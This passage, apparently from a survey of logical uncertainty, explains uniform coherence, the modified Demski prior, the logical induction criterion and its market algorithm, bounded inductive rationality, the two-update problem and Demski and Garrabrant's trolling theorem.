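Uniform coherence was later renamed inductive coherence, as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* records. The wording of the definition also changed. Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) first required efficiently computable sequences, but soon replaced this with a definition that allows any program that prints sentences forever. The sentence to check at time t is the last one the program has finished by then, so patterns that take longer to write down get later deadlines. If the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ steps to write, for example, the reasoner has until about time 2ⁿ to assign it a suitable probability. The 2016 definition returns to efficiently computable sequences but still covers these slower patterns, because repeating the latest finished sentence until the next one is ready turns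 a slow sequence into an efficiently computable one with the same deadlines.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a program approximating a modified version of Demski's prior is uniformly coherent. The modified version draws whole programs at random instead of single sentences. It tosses a coin to produce an endless string of bits, runs the string as a program, and reads the output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. It keeps the entire list if it is consistent with T and everything kept so far, and otherwise discards all of it.

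*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains why this matters. Suppose T proves every member of A₁, A₂, …, but does not prove the general claim that all of them are true. Demski's original process may draw the sentence "some member of this sequence is false" early on and keep it, because T does not refute it. It can then never keep the general claim, and there may be no other single sentence that supports all the theorems at once. The modified process can draw a program that prints A₁, A₂, … without making the general claim. Since the program prints only theorems, no consistent collection of sentences can contradict its output, so the process keeps that output whenever it draws the program. The finished theory may contain both the sequence and the claim that some member is false. In a model of that theory, the false member comes at a position larger than every ordinary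 number.

Adding theorems changes the approximation, because the reasoner can accept Aₙ from a trusted program before finding a proof of it. The finished theory stays the same, since it would contain those theorems anyway.

The computable version does the following on day n:

1. Draw 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, and run each one as a program for 2ⁿ steps.
2. Start with the first n axioms of T and go through the programs in order, adding all the sentences a program has printed unless a limited test rejects the enlarged collection.
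3. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability that A ends up in the collection.

The test rejects a collection if some proof of length at most 2ⁿ derives a contradiction from it. It also rejects a collection if, for some short sentence A, it would reject some part of the collection both with A added and with ¬A added. If a collection passes, at least one of A and ¬A can be added for any short sentence A, and the result will also pass.

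The method is computable but too slow to use, because the program has to consider every possible combination of strings to find the exact probability that step 3 requires. On day 3 there are eight strings of eight bits, which gives 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

### Why the modified prior is uniformly coherent

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the proof mainly to Benja Fallenstein. Let W be a program that efficiently prints a sequence of theorems, and suppose W is 20 bits long. A random string starts with W about once in a million draws. On day 22 there are about four million draws, so the chance that at least one starts with W is about 98%, and it tends to 1 as the days go on.

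W's output can be rejected only if the collection already contains a hidden contradiction from an earlier program. But only finitely many programs come before the first appearance of W, and any contradiction among their outputs has a proof of finite length. After enough days, the test almost certainly catches all of these contradictions. From then on, W's output, which includes Aₙ, almost certainly enters the collection, so Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1. There is no useful bound on how long this takes, because a program can print harmless sentences for an arbitrarily long time before contradicting itself.

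For condition 3, we apply this result to the theorems "exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true". We also need the collection on day n to decide each of the three sentences. A program that prints only Aₙ, or only ¬Aₙ, needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n. Its chance of coming up in one draw therefore falls only as 1/n², while the number of draws doubles every day, so both programs almost certainly come up when n is large. The test cannot reject both, so the collection accepts exactly one of Aₙ and ¬Aₙ. The same holds for Bₙ and Cₙ, so the collection almost certainly contains exactly one of the three, and their probabilities add up to nearly 1. Condition 1 follows because the collection almost certainly accepts ¬F and therefore does not accept F.

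Condition 2 concerns sequences in which each sentence implies the next. In any complete theory, the sentences are either all false, or false up to some point and true from then on. For each of these patterns, some program prints the matching list of sentences and negations. If the finished theory has that pattern, then for large n the collection on day n almost certainly includes whichever of Aₙ and ¬Aₙ is true. Pₙ(Aₙ) therefore converges to the probability that the finished theory contains at least one sentence in the sequence.

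### Easy to write down and easy to prove

A uniformly coherent reasoner can become confident in theorems that are easy to write down long before it can prove them. *Logical Induction* gives a second example, in which prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T cannot prove that it does so for every input. Let Aₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Writing Aₙ down takes almost no time, but proving it by running prg on n may take longer than the age of the universe. A uniformly coherent reasoner still becomes nearly certain of Aₙ by day n, for all large n. Logical inductors have the same property, called provability induction.

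This holds even if nobody knows that the sequence consists of theorems. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then for each n, T can prove by checking cases that the conjecture holds for every even number above 2 with at most n digits. The probability of the nth claim on day n therefore tends to 1, although, as before, the conjecture itself may never reach probability 1.

Some theorems have short proofs but are hard to list. Consider the last digit of the largest prime factor of 2ⁿ + 1. Factoring the number gives a short proof, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers in general, so as far as anyone knows, no efficiently computable sequence has the correct answer for n as its nth member. Uniform coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to nearly 1 on day n, but it does not require the reasoner to favour the right digit by then.

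In this sense, a theorem is easy when it appears early in a sequence that a simple program can write down, however long its proof is. This notion is useful for comparing sequences but of little use for judging a single theorem, because every theorem belongs to the sequence that repeats it forever, and the conditions do not specify how many repetitions the reasoner needs. Changing all the probabilities for the first trillion days would not affect uniform coherence.

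### Self-knowledge and frequencies

The three conditions imply some self-knowledge, although none of them is explicitly about it. A program computes Pₙ, so running it settles whether Pₙ(Aₙ) > 0.99, and T can prove the result. If the Aₙ form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the claim "Pₙ(Aₙ) > 0.99" is true for all large n. After we replace the finitely many exceptions with 1 = 1, these claims form another efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so their probabilities also tend to 1. This is an asymptotic version of the first derivation principle. The same argument gives approximate self-knowledge wherever Pₙ(Aₙ) converges.

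It gives no guarantee when Pₙ(Aₙ) keeps changing. Let Gₙ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "Pₙ(Gₙ) < 1/2". If Pₙ(Gₙ) were below 1/2 on every day from some point on, the later Gₙ would be theorems, and their probabilities would tend to 1. If it were at least 1/2 on every such day, T would refute the later Gₙ, and their probabilities would tend to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so Pₙ(Gₙ) is below 1/2 on infinitely many days and at least 1/2 on infinitely many others. The three conditions don't force it to settle near 1/2, as good knowledge of the reasoner's own probabilities would require.

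A larger omission is that uniform coherence doesn't require probabilities to match frequencies. When the reasoner is asked about a sequence of remote digits of π, uniform coherence makes the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to nearly 1, but it allows the reasoner to give the digit 7 a probability of 0.9 every time instead of the sensible 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues state the missing requirement for a sequence of computations, one tenth of which output 1. If no polynomial-time method predicts the outputs with a smaller average squared error than always answering 0.1, the reasoner's probabilities for an output of 1 should approach 0.1. They see no reason to expect every uniformly coherent program to meet this requirement.

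*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this prior cannot learn frequencies, even the bias of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. As a group, programs that predict every toss lose weight whenever some of them are wrong. After 100 tosses, those that have been right throughout have a total weight of roughly 2⁻⁸⁸. A program that makes no predictions until toss 101 needs only about 13 extra bits to specify when to start, so such programs have far more weight, although they have learned nothing from the first 100 tosses.

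*Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* withdraws the argument in this form. The argument seems to work if one adds each result to the axioms, but not if one conditions on the results. Under conditioning, a program that skips the first 100 tosses leaves them for later programs to fill in, and these must also match the results, so skipping tosses no longer avoids the penalty. The revised argument leaves it unclear how well the prior learns frequencies. It also concerns coin tosses, which T does not decide, whereas the digits of π can be proved.

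A second paper by Garrabrant and two colleagues, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, does address frequencies. Its algorithm uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones. It judges each forecaster on widely spaced predictions so that results can arrive in between. MIRI reported that neither paper's method seemed to help with the other's problem, and left open whether a single algorithm could both respect provable relations and learn frequencies.

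## The logical induction criterion and its algorithm

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a single algorithm that can do both and lists seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm for only two of these properties: a program can carry it out, and no efficient betting strategy can exploit its probabilities. Ten more follow from those two. "Exploit" needs an exact definition because a reasoner that is not logically omniscient will always lose some bets to a bookie who has done more calculation.

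### Theorems, prices and traders

A deductive process is a program that lists theorems of T. Each day it outputs a finite list that includes everything from the day before, and every theorem eventually appears. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

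The reasoner's probabilities are prices. If Pₙ(A) = 0.75, then on day n anyone may buy or sell a share of A for 75 cents, and a share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The algorithm described below gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any one day, so the day's beliefs fit in a finite table. The table records what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could work out with more time. Similarly, most people already know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long row to tell whether their sum is even.

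A trader is a program that writes an order to buy and sell shares on each day n, running in time polynomial in n. Each quantity in the order can be a formula that combines rational numbers and the prices of that day and earlier days, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x). For example, the order can be "buy 0.8 − Pₙ(A) shares of A", where a negative quantity means selling.

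### Why orders vary continuously with prices

A trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a small change in the prices never makes an order jump. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit any market. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence X that T proves equivalent to "the price of X today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader could buy one share of X whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At 49 cents, X is true, and the trader makes 51 cents by buying. At 50 cents, X is false, and the trader makes 50 cents by selling. The trader profits in the same way at every other price.

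A continuous order that buys at some prices and sells at others must be zero at some price in between. For example, a trader could order 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p, with a limit of one share either way. It buys a full share at 49 cents, sells a full share at 51 cents, and does nothing at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as letting traders see prices with only finite precision. The reflection principle avoids the same paradox in a similar way, by requiring certainty only about strict inequalities.

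### When a trader exploits the market

A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that a truth table allows. It is plausible on day n if every theorem listed by day n is true in it. Before the process lists anything relevant to the 87,653rd digit of π, there are plausible worlds in which D3 ("the digit is 3") is true, and others in which D3 and D7 are both true. Once the process lists D7, worlds in which D7 is false are no longer plausible. Worlds in which D3 and D7 are both true remain plausible until the process lists ¬D3 or something that implies it by a truth table. The plausible worlds are the rows of the bookie's table that the derivations so far have not ruled out.

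In a given world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus $1 for each share it owns of a true sentence, minus $1 for each share of a true sentence it has sold. Suppose a trader starts with no cash, buys three shares of A at 40 cents and sells two shares of B at 30 cents, which leaves it with −$0.60 in cash. Its holdings are worth $2.40 if only A is true, $0.40 if both are true, and −$2.60 if only B is true.

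A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process lists this theorem on day 20, the trader's lowest value is −$9.50, reached on day 19 in worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2. Those worlds are no longer plausible from day 20 on, so each share earns a profit of 50 cents. By day 1,000 the trader's profit is $500 in every plausible world, and it continues to grow without limit.

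The lower limit excludes traders who make money only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose the price of an unsettled sentence A keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Every round makes a profit. But after the trader buys the 1,000 shares, its holdings are worth −$378 in the worlds where A is false, and this potential loss grows about tenfold each round. Because the potential loss has no limit, the trader does not exploit the market. A trader that buys and sells a single share each time does exploit it, because its holdings are never worth less than −$0.40 and it gains 20 cents per swing.

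A trader can exploit the market without ever being sure of a profit. Suppose T neither proves nor refutes A, and the price of A falls to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A trader that buys one share at each of these prices spends less than $1 in total, but the value of its holdings grows without limit in the worlds where A is true. Those worlds always remain plausible, so the trader exploits the market even though A is never proved and the shares never pay out. This is why a logical inductor is non-dogmatic.

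The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market relative to the given deductive process. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

### Prices that add up to more than one

Suppose P(A) + P(¬A) exceeds one by s. A trader can sell s shares of A and s shares of ¬A each day. If the prices are 0.60 and 0.50, then s is 0.1, and the trader gets 6 cents for A and 5 cents for ¬A. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every world, so the trader owes 10 cents and keeps 1 cent. In general, the trader makes s² dollars a day with no risk. If the sum stays at 1.1, the trader's gains have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

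In a logical inductor, the excess s must therefore shrink to zero quickly. Since the trade carries no risk, a trader can multiply its order on day n by 2ⁿ, a number that takes only about n binary digits to write. It makes 2ⁿs² dollars that day. For the total to stay finite, s must shrink at least as fast as 1/2^(n/2), up to a constant factor. A similar trader buys both shares when the prices sum to less than one.

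D3 and D7 are different because a truth table does not show that they exclude each other. If a share of each costs 90 cents, selling one of each brings in $1.80, but in some plausible worlds both are true and the trader owes $2. Once the process lists ¬(D3 ∧ D7), the same sale makes at least 80 cents in every plausible world. A trader can wait for this or bet earlier and risk losing 20 cents.

### Prices at which a trader cannot profit

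The algorithm has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the market maker, the budgeter and the trading firm. The market maker receives a single trader's order for the day as a formula, before that day's prices are set, and searches for prices at which the order makes no money.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at 1 or 0. An order mentions only finitely many sentences, so their possible prices form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The rule is a continuous function from this cube to itself, so by the theorem it leaves at least one point in the cube unchanged. At the prices given by that point, the trader either does not trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0,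 and it cannot profit from any of these in any world.

The trader may be a combination of others with different opinions. Suppose that at price p one trader orders 0.8 − p shares of A and another orders 2(0.2 − p). Together they order

(0.8 − p) + 2(0.2 − p) = 1.2 − 3p,

which is zero at p = 0.4. At that price, one buys 0.4 shares and the other sells 0.4 shares. If A is true, the buyer gains 24 cents and the seller loses 24 cents, and if A is false, the buyer loses 16 cents to the seller. The combined trader makes nothing either way. The price is an average of the two opinions, 0.8 and 0.2, with double weight on 0.2 because that trader's orders respond twice as strongly to the price.

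Applying the adjustment rule repeatedly would not find this price. The rule changes p to p + 1.2 − 3p, or 1.2 − 2p, within the limits of 0 and 1. Starting from 0.5, the price goes to 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The market maker therefore searches all finite tables of rational prices until it finds one at which the order makes at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Because orders are continuous, some rational prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test. The test is finite because it only has to consider the possible truth values of the sentences in the order. Over all days, the trader can make at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

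A program can find these prices, unlike the values of a reflective distribution, because each day involves only finitely many sentences and a small error is acceptable.

### Budgets and the trading firm

The market maker can defeat one trader, so the remaining task is to combine all polynomial-time traders into one. This is difficult because a trader with unlimited losses could cancel out the gains of all the others.

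The budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Suppose the budget is $10, and the trader's holdings are worth −$8 in the worst plausible world. If today's order could lose another $5 in that world, the budgeter multiplies the whole order by 2/5, so that it can lose only $2. If the original trader's holdings would have reached −$10 in a plausible world on some earlier day, the budgeter cancels all its later orders. It doesn't change the orders of a trader whose holdings always stay above −b dollars. Every trader that exploits the market has a lower limit on the value of its holdings, so with a large enough budget its orders are never changed.

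The trading firm needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. No program can determine for every other program whether it runs in polynomial time, but the firm can list every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows, and uses an empty order if the program has not finished by then. The resulting list contains all polynomial-time traders and no slower ones.

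On day n, the firm combines the orders of the first n traders. It includes each trader once for every whole-dollar budget from $1 up, and multiplies the order of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b). The firm can add up these infinitely many orders because, on any given day, budgets above some computable size don't restrict the trader, so it can combine their terms into one.

Each trader in the mixture can lose at most its budget times its weight, and these products add up to $2. The firm's holdings are therefore never worth less than −$2 in a plausible world. Now suppose trader 7 exploits the market and never needs a budget of more than $3. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If its holdings reach a value of V dollars in some plausible world, the firm's holdings in that world are worth at least

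V/1,024 − 2,

because all the other traders together cost the firm at most $2. If V has no upper limit, neither does the firm's value, so the firm exploits the market as well. (The firm ignores trader 7 until day 7, but this changes V only by a fixed amount.)

On each day of the full algorithm, the firm works out its combined order from the earlier prices, and the market maker sets new prices at which that order makes almost nothing. The firm never makes more than $1, so it does not exploit the market. Therefore no polynomial-time trader does either, which proves the theorem.

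The proof also gives a limit on each trader's profit. Since V/1,024 − 2 is at most 1, trader 7 can make at most $3,072. For trader 1,000 with the same budget, the limit is 3 × 2¹⁰⁰³ dollars, a number with more than 300 digits. If a simple strategy happens to come late in the list, the market may therefore make a very large number of mistakes before that strategy stops making money.

The market maker does not use the list of theorems. Theorems affect prices only through the traders, which may search for proofs themselves, and through the traders' budgets. Suppose the deductive process lists D7 while its price is 0.1. A trader that has sold D7 now loses on that sale in every plausible world, and if it keeps selling at prices below 1, it eventually exhausts any budget. A trader that buys only listed theorems can never lose money, so it never exhausts its budget. As fewer and fewer sellers remain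 to oppose such buyers, the price of D7 has to approach 1.

### How the criterion weakens the ban on Dutch books

By the classical standard, a reasoner is at fault if anyone, whatever they know, could guarantee a profit from a single set of bets against it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker version of this standard, in which the bookie must be a polynomial-time program and a bounded profit does not count, however large.

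A logical inductor may still lose a bet on D7 to a bookie who has computed the digit, as long as the same strategy does not keep winning. Suppose that, for each n, the reasoner prices each of the ten possible values of the 2ⁿth digit of π at ten cents. A trader that always bought the true digit would make 90 cents each time. But as far as anyone knows, no program can find the 2ⁿth digit in time polynomial in n, so no trader can follow this strategy.

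The logical induction criterion helps meet Eells's demand for a standard that separates simple logical facts from complicated ones, because it measures complexity by the bookie's computing time. This includes only the time needed to find the bets, and the deductive process can take arbitrarily long to settle them. However, the criterion applies to whole sequences of bets, so it cannot show that any single probability is unreasonable.

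The traders must be limited in some way, because every computable market loses to some computable trader. Let Xₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time can run the market's program to find out whether Xₙ is true, then buy one share if it is and sell one if it isn't. The order is a fixed number, so it satisfies the continuity condition. The trader makes at least 50 cents when the process settles Xₙ. If the trader waits for each bet to settle before placing the next, it never risks more than 50 cents beyond its earlier gains, and its profits grow without limit. The traders must therefore have less computing time than the market. For the same reason, a logical inductor over PA cannot run in polynomial time.

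The choice of polynomial time is mostly a matter of convenience. A polynomial-time program that calls another one still runs in polynomial time, so proofs can build complicated traders out of simple ones. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would give less capable inductors that run faster. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, states that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition.

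### Running time

The 2016 paper gives no formula for the algorithm's running time. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that they aimed for clear theory instead of efficiency, and that the time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. The search for prices alone makes the algorithm impractical. If a day's order involves only ten sentences and two decimal places are enough, the market maker has more than 10²⁰ tables of prices to consider and may have to check each one against 1,024 combinations of truth values.

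For any logical inductor over a theory like PA, no computable function can give, for each theorem A and each margin e, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − e. Faster computers would not remove this limit. Such a function would let a program decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for PA. Given a sentence A, the program would search for a proof of A. At the same time, it would try smaller and smaller values of e, searching for a day later than the one the function gives on which the price is at or below 1 − e. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If A is not a theorem, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds.

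This leaves open how quickly an inductor could learn particular kinds of sentences, and how much computing time faster learning would take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies the lack of such effective estimates as a gap in the theory, and adds that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that it does not select which questions to work on, so someone who needs an answer to one question cannot direct its computation to that question.

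### From prices to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that an agent cannot make decisions simply by choosing the option with the highest expected value according to a logical inductor's prices, because the prices need not be sensible about what would happen if the agent chose an option that it does not choose. Occasional random choices would solve the problem, but Oesterheld et al. do not think that rationality should require them. Their theory instead judges an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

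The agent faces a new set of options in each round. It chooses one, estimates its reward between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. Hypotheses take the place of traders. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
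2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely often. By condition 1, the agent must then earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits better than chance, it can do this only by taking the sure payment in almost every round. If the sure payment were 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended the digit and promised 0.49 would earn more than it promised on average, and the agent would learn to take the digit.

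The theory also covers cases in which an option's value depends on what the agent chooses. Suppose one option is worth 0.5, and the other is worth 1 if the agent chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew both values and took the better option would contradict itself, as a reasoner with exact self-knowledge does when it considers G. A boundedly rational inductive agent never has to know the value of the option it doesn't take. It learns to take the first option in almost every round, because the second is worth 0 whenever the agent takes it.

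The construction replaces the market with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always save enough to be tested again, while the total allowance given to all hypotheses in a round shrinks to zero.

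Oesterheld and colleagues prove much more about running time than the 2016 paper does. If every hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps in round t, their agent takes about g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. They also show that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers all such hypotheses cannot run within g(t) steps. An auction takes less computation than a market because it only has to find the highest bid, while the market maker has to find prices for many sentences at once.

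Unlike a logical inductor, the agent does not tie its estimates to logic. Its hypotheses make money from rewards and cannot trade A against ¬A, so nothing forces its estimates for related claims to be consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion could imply the coherence that logical inductors have. They conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors with added pseudo-randomness. For now, the theory extends the idea of logical induction to decisions but does not help with the derivation principles.

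### The criterion in work from 2026

In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) calls logical induction "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Levine suggests using it for programs like Critch's, which read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with a logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continued.

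*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) names logical induction as a forerunner and applies a finite version of the idea to language models. The prices are the probabilities a model gives to "yes" when asked whether a claim is true. A trader may bet on at most k related claims at once, and the model passes at level k if no such trader can guarantee a profit above a set amount. For a fixed k, checking this takes polynomial time. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

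Training a model against such traders reduced the profits from negation about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this. These results come from a single-author preprint, and they also show the limits of traders who know only how claims are related. The largest model's measured incoherence was close to zero, but it was almost certain about most claims. A model that is certain of a falsehood and gives its negation probability zero offers these traders no guaranteed profit. In logical induction, the deductive process eventually settles bets on provable and refutable sentences, so a market that kept making confident mistakes of this kind would lose money whenever a polynomial-time trader could predict them.

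## Changing beliefs when a statement is proved

A coherent distribution already gives every theorem probability one, so a proof never changes it, but a reasoner that computes its probabilities has to update when it finds a proof. If it gives A probability 0.3 and then finds a proof of A, P(A) should become 1, but it is not obvious how much the probabilities of other sentences affected by the proof should change. The standard way to update on an ordinary observation is to condition on it. Demski and Garrabrant noticed that none of the distributions they had designed for logical uncertainty treated proofs this way.

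### The two-update problem

A reasoner can take account of a sentence by conditioning on it, or by adding it to the axioms and rebuilding the distribution from the start. The results can differ, as Demski's random theories show. Suppose the random process draws only from the sentences A, ¬A, B and ¬B, with equal probability, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. Each of the four combinations of truth values for A and B then has probability 1/4. A proof of A → B then rules out the combination in which A is true and B is false.

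Conditioning on A → B rules out the combination of A and ¬B and divides the probability equally among the other three, so P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If A → B is instead an axiom from the start, a run that begins with A always ends with both sentences true, and a run that begins with B does so half of the time. Runs that begin with ¬A or ¬B always end with ¬A. Each beginning has probability 1/4, so P(A) is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The results differ because conditioning discards the runs that ended with A and ¬B, while the axiom makes those runs end in one of the other combinations.

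Demski calls this the two-update problem. If the list of axioms is finite, one could define the distribution with those axioms as the original distribution conditioned on them, but he thinks this misses the point. The program that estimates the distribution still searches for contradictions and drops sentences when it finds one. This changes its estimates in a way that doesn't look like conditioning.

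Paul Christiano's "paradox of ignorance" suggests that it may be a problem if proving a statement changes an agent's beliefs differently from observing it. Two agents use the same definition of P and consider a claim that every number has some property. The claim is true, but PA cannot prove it. Both agents have a machine that checks one number at a time and takes longer for larger numbers. The agent with more computing power has already proved the small cases, so it gives them probability one and learns nothing when the machine confirms them. The weaker agent can condition on each small case as the machine confirms it, and may become confident of the general claim sooner. Demski notes that this is far from a formal proof of a problem, since proving a case might raise the stronger agent's confidence in the general claim just as much as observing it would. But this is hard to guarantee when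 the two updates follow different rules.

The obvious remedy is to start with a distribution that contains no information about arithmetic and condition it on each proof. The simplest version gives every sentence that is not a truth-functional combination of others probability 1/2, independently of the rest. If A and B are two such sentences, a proof of A → B rules out one of four equally likely combinations and lowers the odds of A from 1:1 to 1:2. A proof of B → A doubles the odds instead. Since arithmetic has infinitely many proofs of both kinds, the probability of A never converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push it up or down.

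### Conditioning on provability

Demski proposed conditioning on □A, the claim that PA proves A, using a distribution that already connects □A with A. The connection comes from provability logic, which studies formulas built from sentence letters, □ and the truth-table connectives. The system GL contains the laws of □ that PA can prove. GLS contains all the laws that are true of PA's proofs, whether or not PA can prove them, including □A → A for every A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it proves A.

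GLS is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula belongs to it. A distribution can therefore be both computable and coherent with GLS, which is impossible for PA. To apply GLS to arithmetic, one keeps □ and the connectives and treats each part of a sentence not built from them as a single letter. GLS therefore has no rules for quantifiers, and a GLS-coherent reasoner need not treat "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" as equivalent.

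Demski constructs such a distribution by drawing random sentences as before and rejecting a sentence only if GLS shows that it contradicts those already kept. For each sentence A, either A or ¬A eventually enters the collection, so a program can follow enough of the possible runs to estimate P(A) to any accuracy.

Suppose PA proves that exactly one of A₁, …, Aₖ is true, and call this theorem C. The distribution assigns probability 1 to □C → C, so conditioning on □C gives C probability 1. The probabilities of A₁, …, Aₖ then add up to 1. Conditioning on each proof thus removes one failure of coherence, without any other kind of update.

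Being certain of □A → A for every A is consistent with Löb's theorem, because □ means provability in PA and the distribution assigns probability 1 to some statements that PA does not prove. The reasoner is like someone who accepts PA and also accepts that PA's theorems are true.

The argument for the proposal concerns reflective consistency, which means that a reasoner should not want to replace its own way of changing its mind. Vladimir Slepnev's version of a problem called counterfactual mugging shows what can go wrong. A very reliable predictor calculates the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is 1, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had the digit been 0. Someone who gives each digit probability 1/2 values the policy of paying at

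0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Someone who has already calculated that the digit is 0 expects only to lose $100, so they refuse to pay. A reasoner that knows it will face this problem therefore has a reason to avoid learning the digit, or to commit in advance to paying.

Demski concluded that the reasoner should choose its whole policy using a fixed distribution that includes no mathematical knowledge. In most situations, which involve no such predictor, the policy chosen for the case where C is proved should still look best after the proof. Conditioning achieves this because a plan's expected value in that case depends on the same conditional probabilities before and after the proof. GLS makes those probabilities consistent with C. Updating on □C instead of C also lets the reasoner treat another computer's proof like its own, which Demski calls a "naturalistic" update.

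### The trolling theorem

Demski later found a serious problem with conditioning on proofs. If a mathematician updates this way, someone who chooses which proofs to show them can drive their confidence up or down as far as desired without lying. He summarized the result as "all mathematicians are trollable." Garrabrant is mainly responsible for the simpler version, in which the mathematician conditions on theorems rather than proofs.

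Let P be a computable, propositionally coherent distribution that is weakly non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives no theorem of PA probability zero. Let A be a sentence with P(A) strictly between 0 and 1. Then PA has a theorem t such that

P(t given A) ≤ 1/2.

Suppose it did not. Every theorem would have probability above 1/2 given A, so every refutable sentence, being the negation of a theorem up to a double "not", would have probability below 1/2 given A. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2, but they are recursively inseparable. (This assumes that the program computes the probabilities exactly. The result also holds without that assumption, though the proof takes another step.)

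The troll now shows the mathematician a proof of A → t. This is a theorem because t is. Conditioning on it has a simple effect on the odds of A:

1. A ∧ (A → t) is equivalent to A ∧ t, whose probability is at most half of P(A).
2. ¬A ∧ (A → t) is equivalent to ¬A, so ¬A loses nothing.
3. The new odds of A are P(A ∧ t)/P(¬A), which is at most half of P(A)/P(¬A).

The new distribution is again computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic. Unless P(A) has already dropped to zero, the troll can repeat the step with another theorem. If P(A) starts at 1/2, the odds on A are 1 to 1. After ten steps they are at most 1 to 1,024, so P(A) is at most 1/1,025.

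To raise P(A), the troll applies the same method to ¬A. If the odds of A are 1 to 1,024, twenty steps bring them to at least 1,024 to 1. If PA can neither prove nor refute A, the troll can continue forever, and P(A) need not converge. If PA can settle A, P(A) will reach the right value once A is proved or refuted, but before then the troll can make the mathematician almost certain of the wrong answer.

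Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably lose some confidence in the axiom. In the theorem, however, t is true whether or not A is, so its truth should not count against A.

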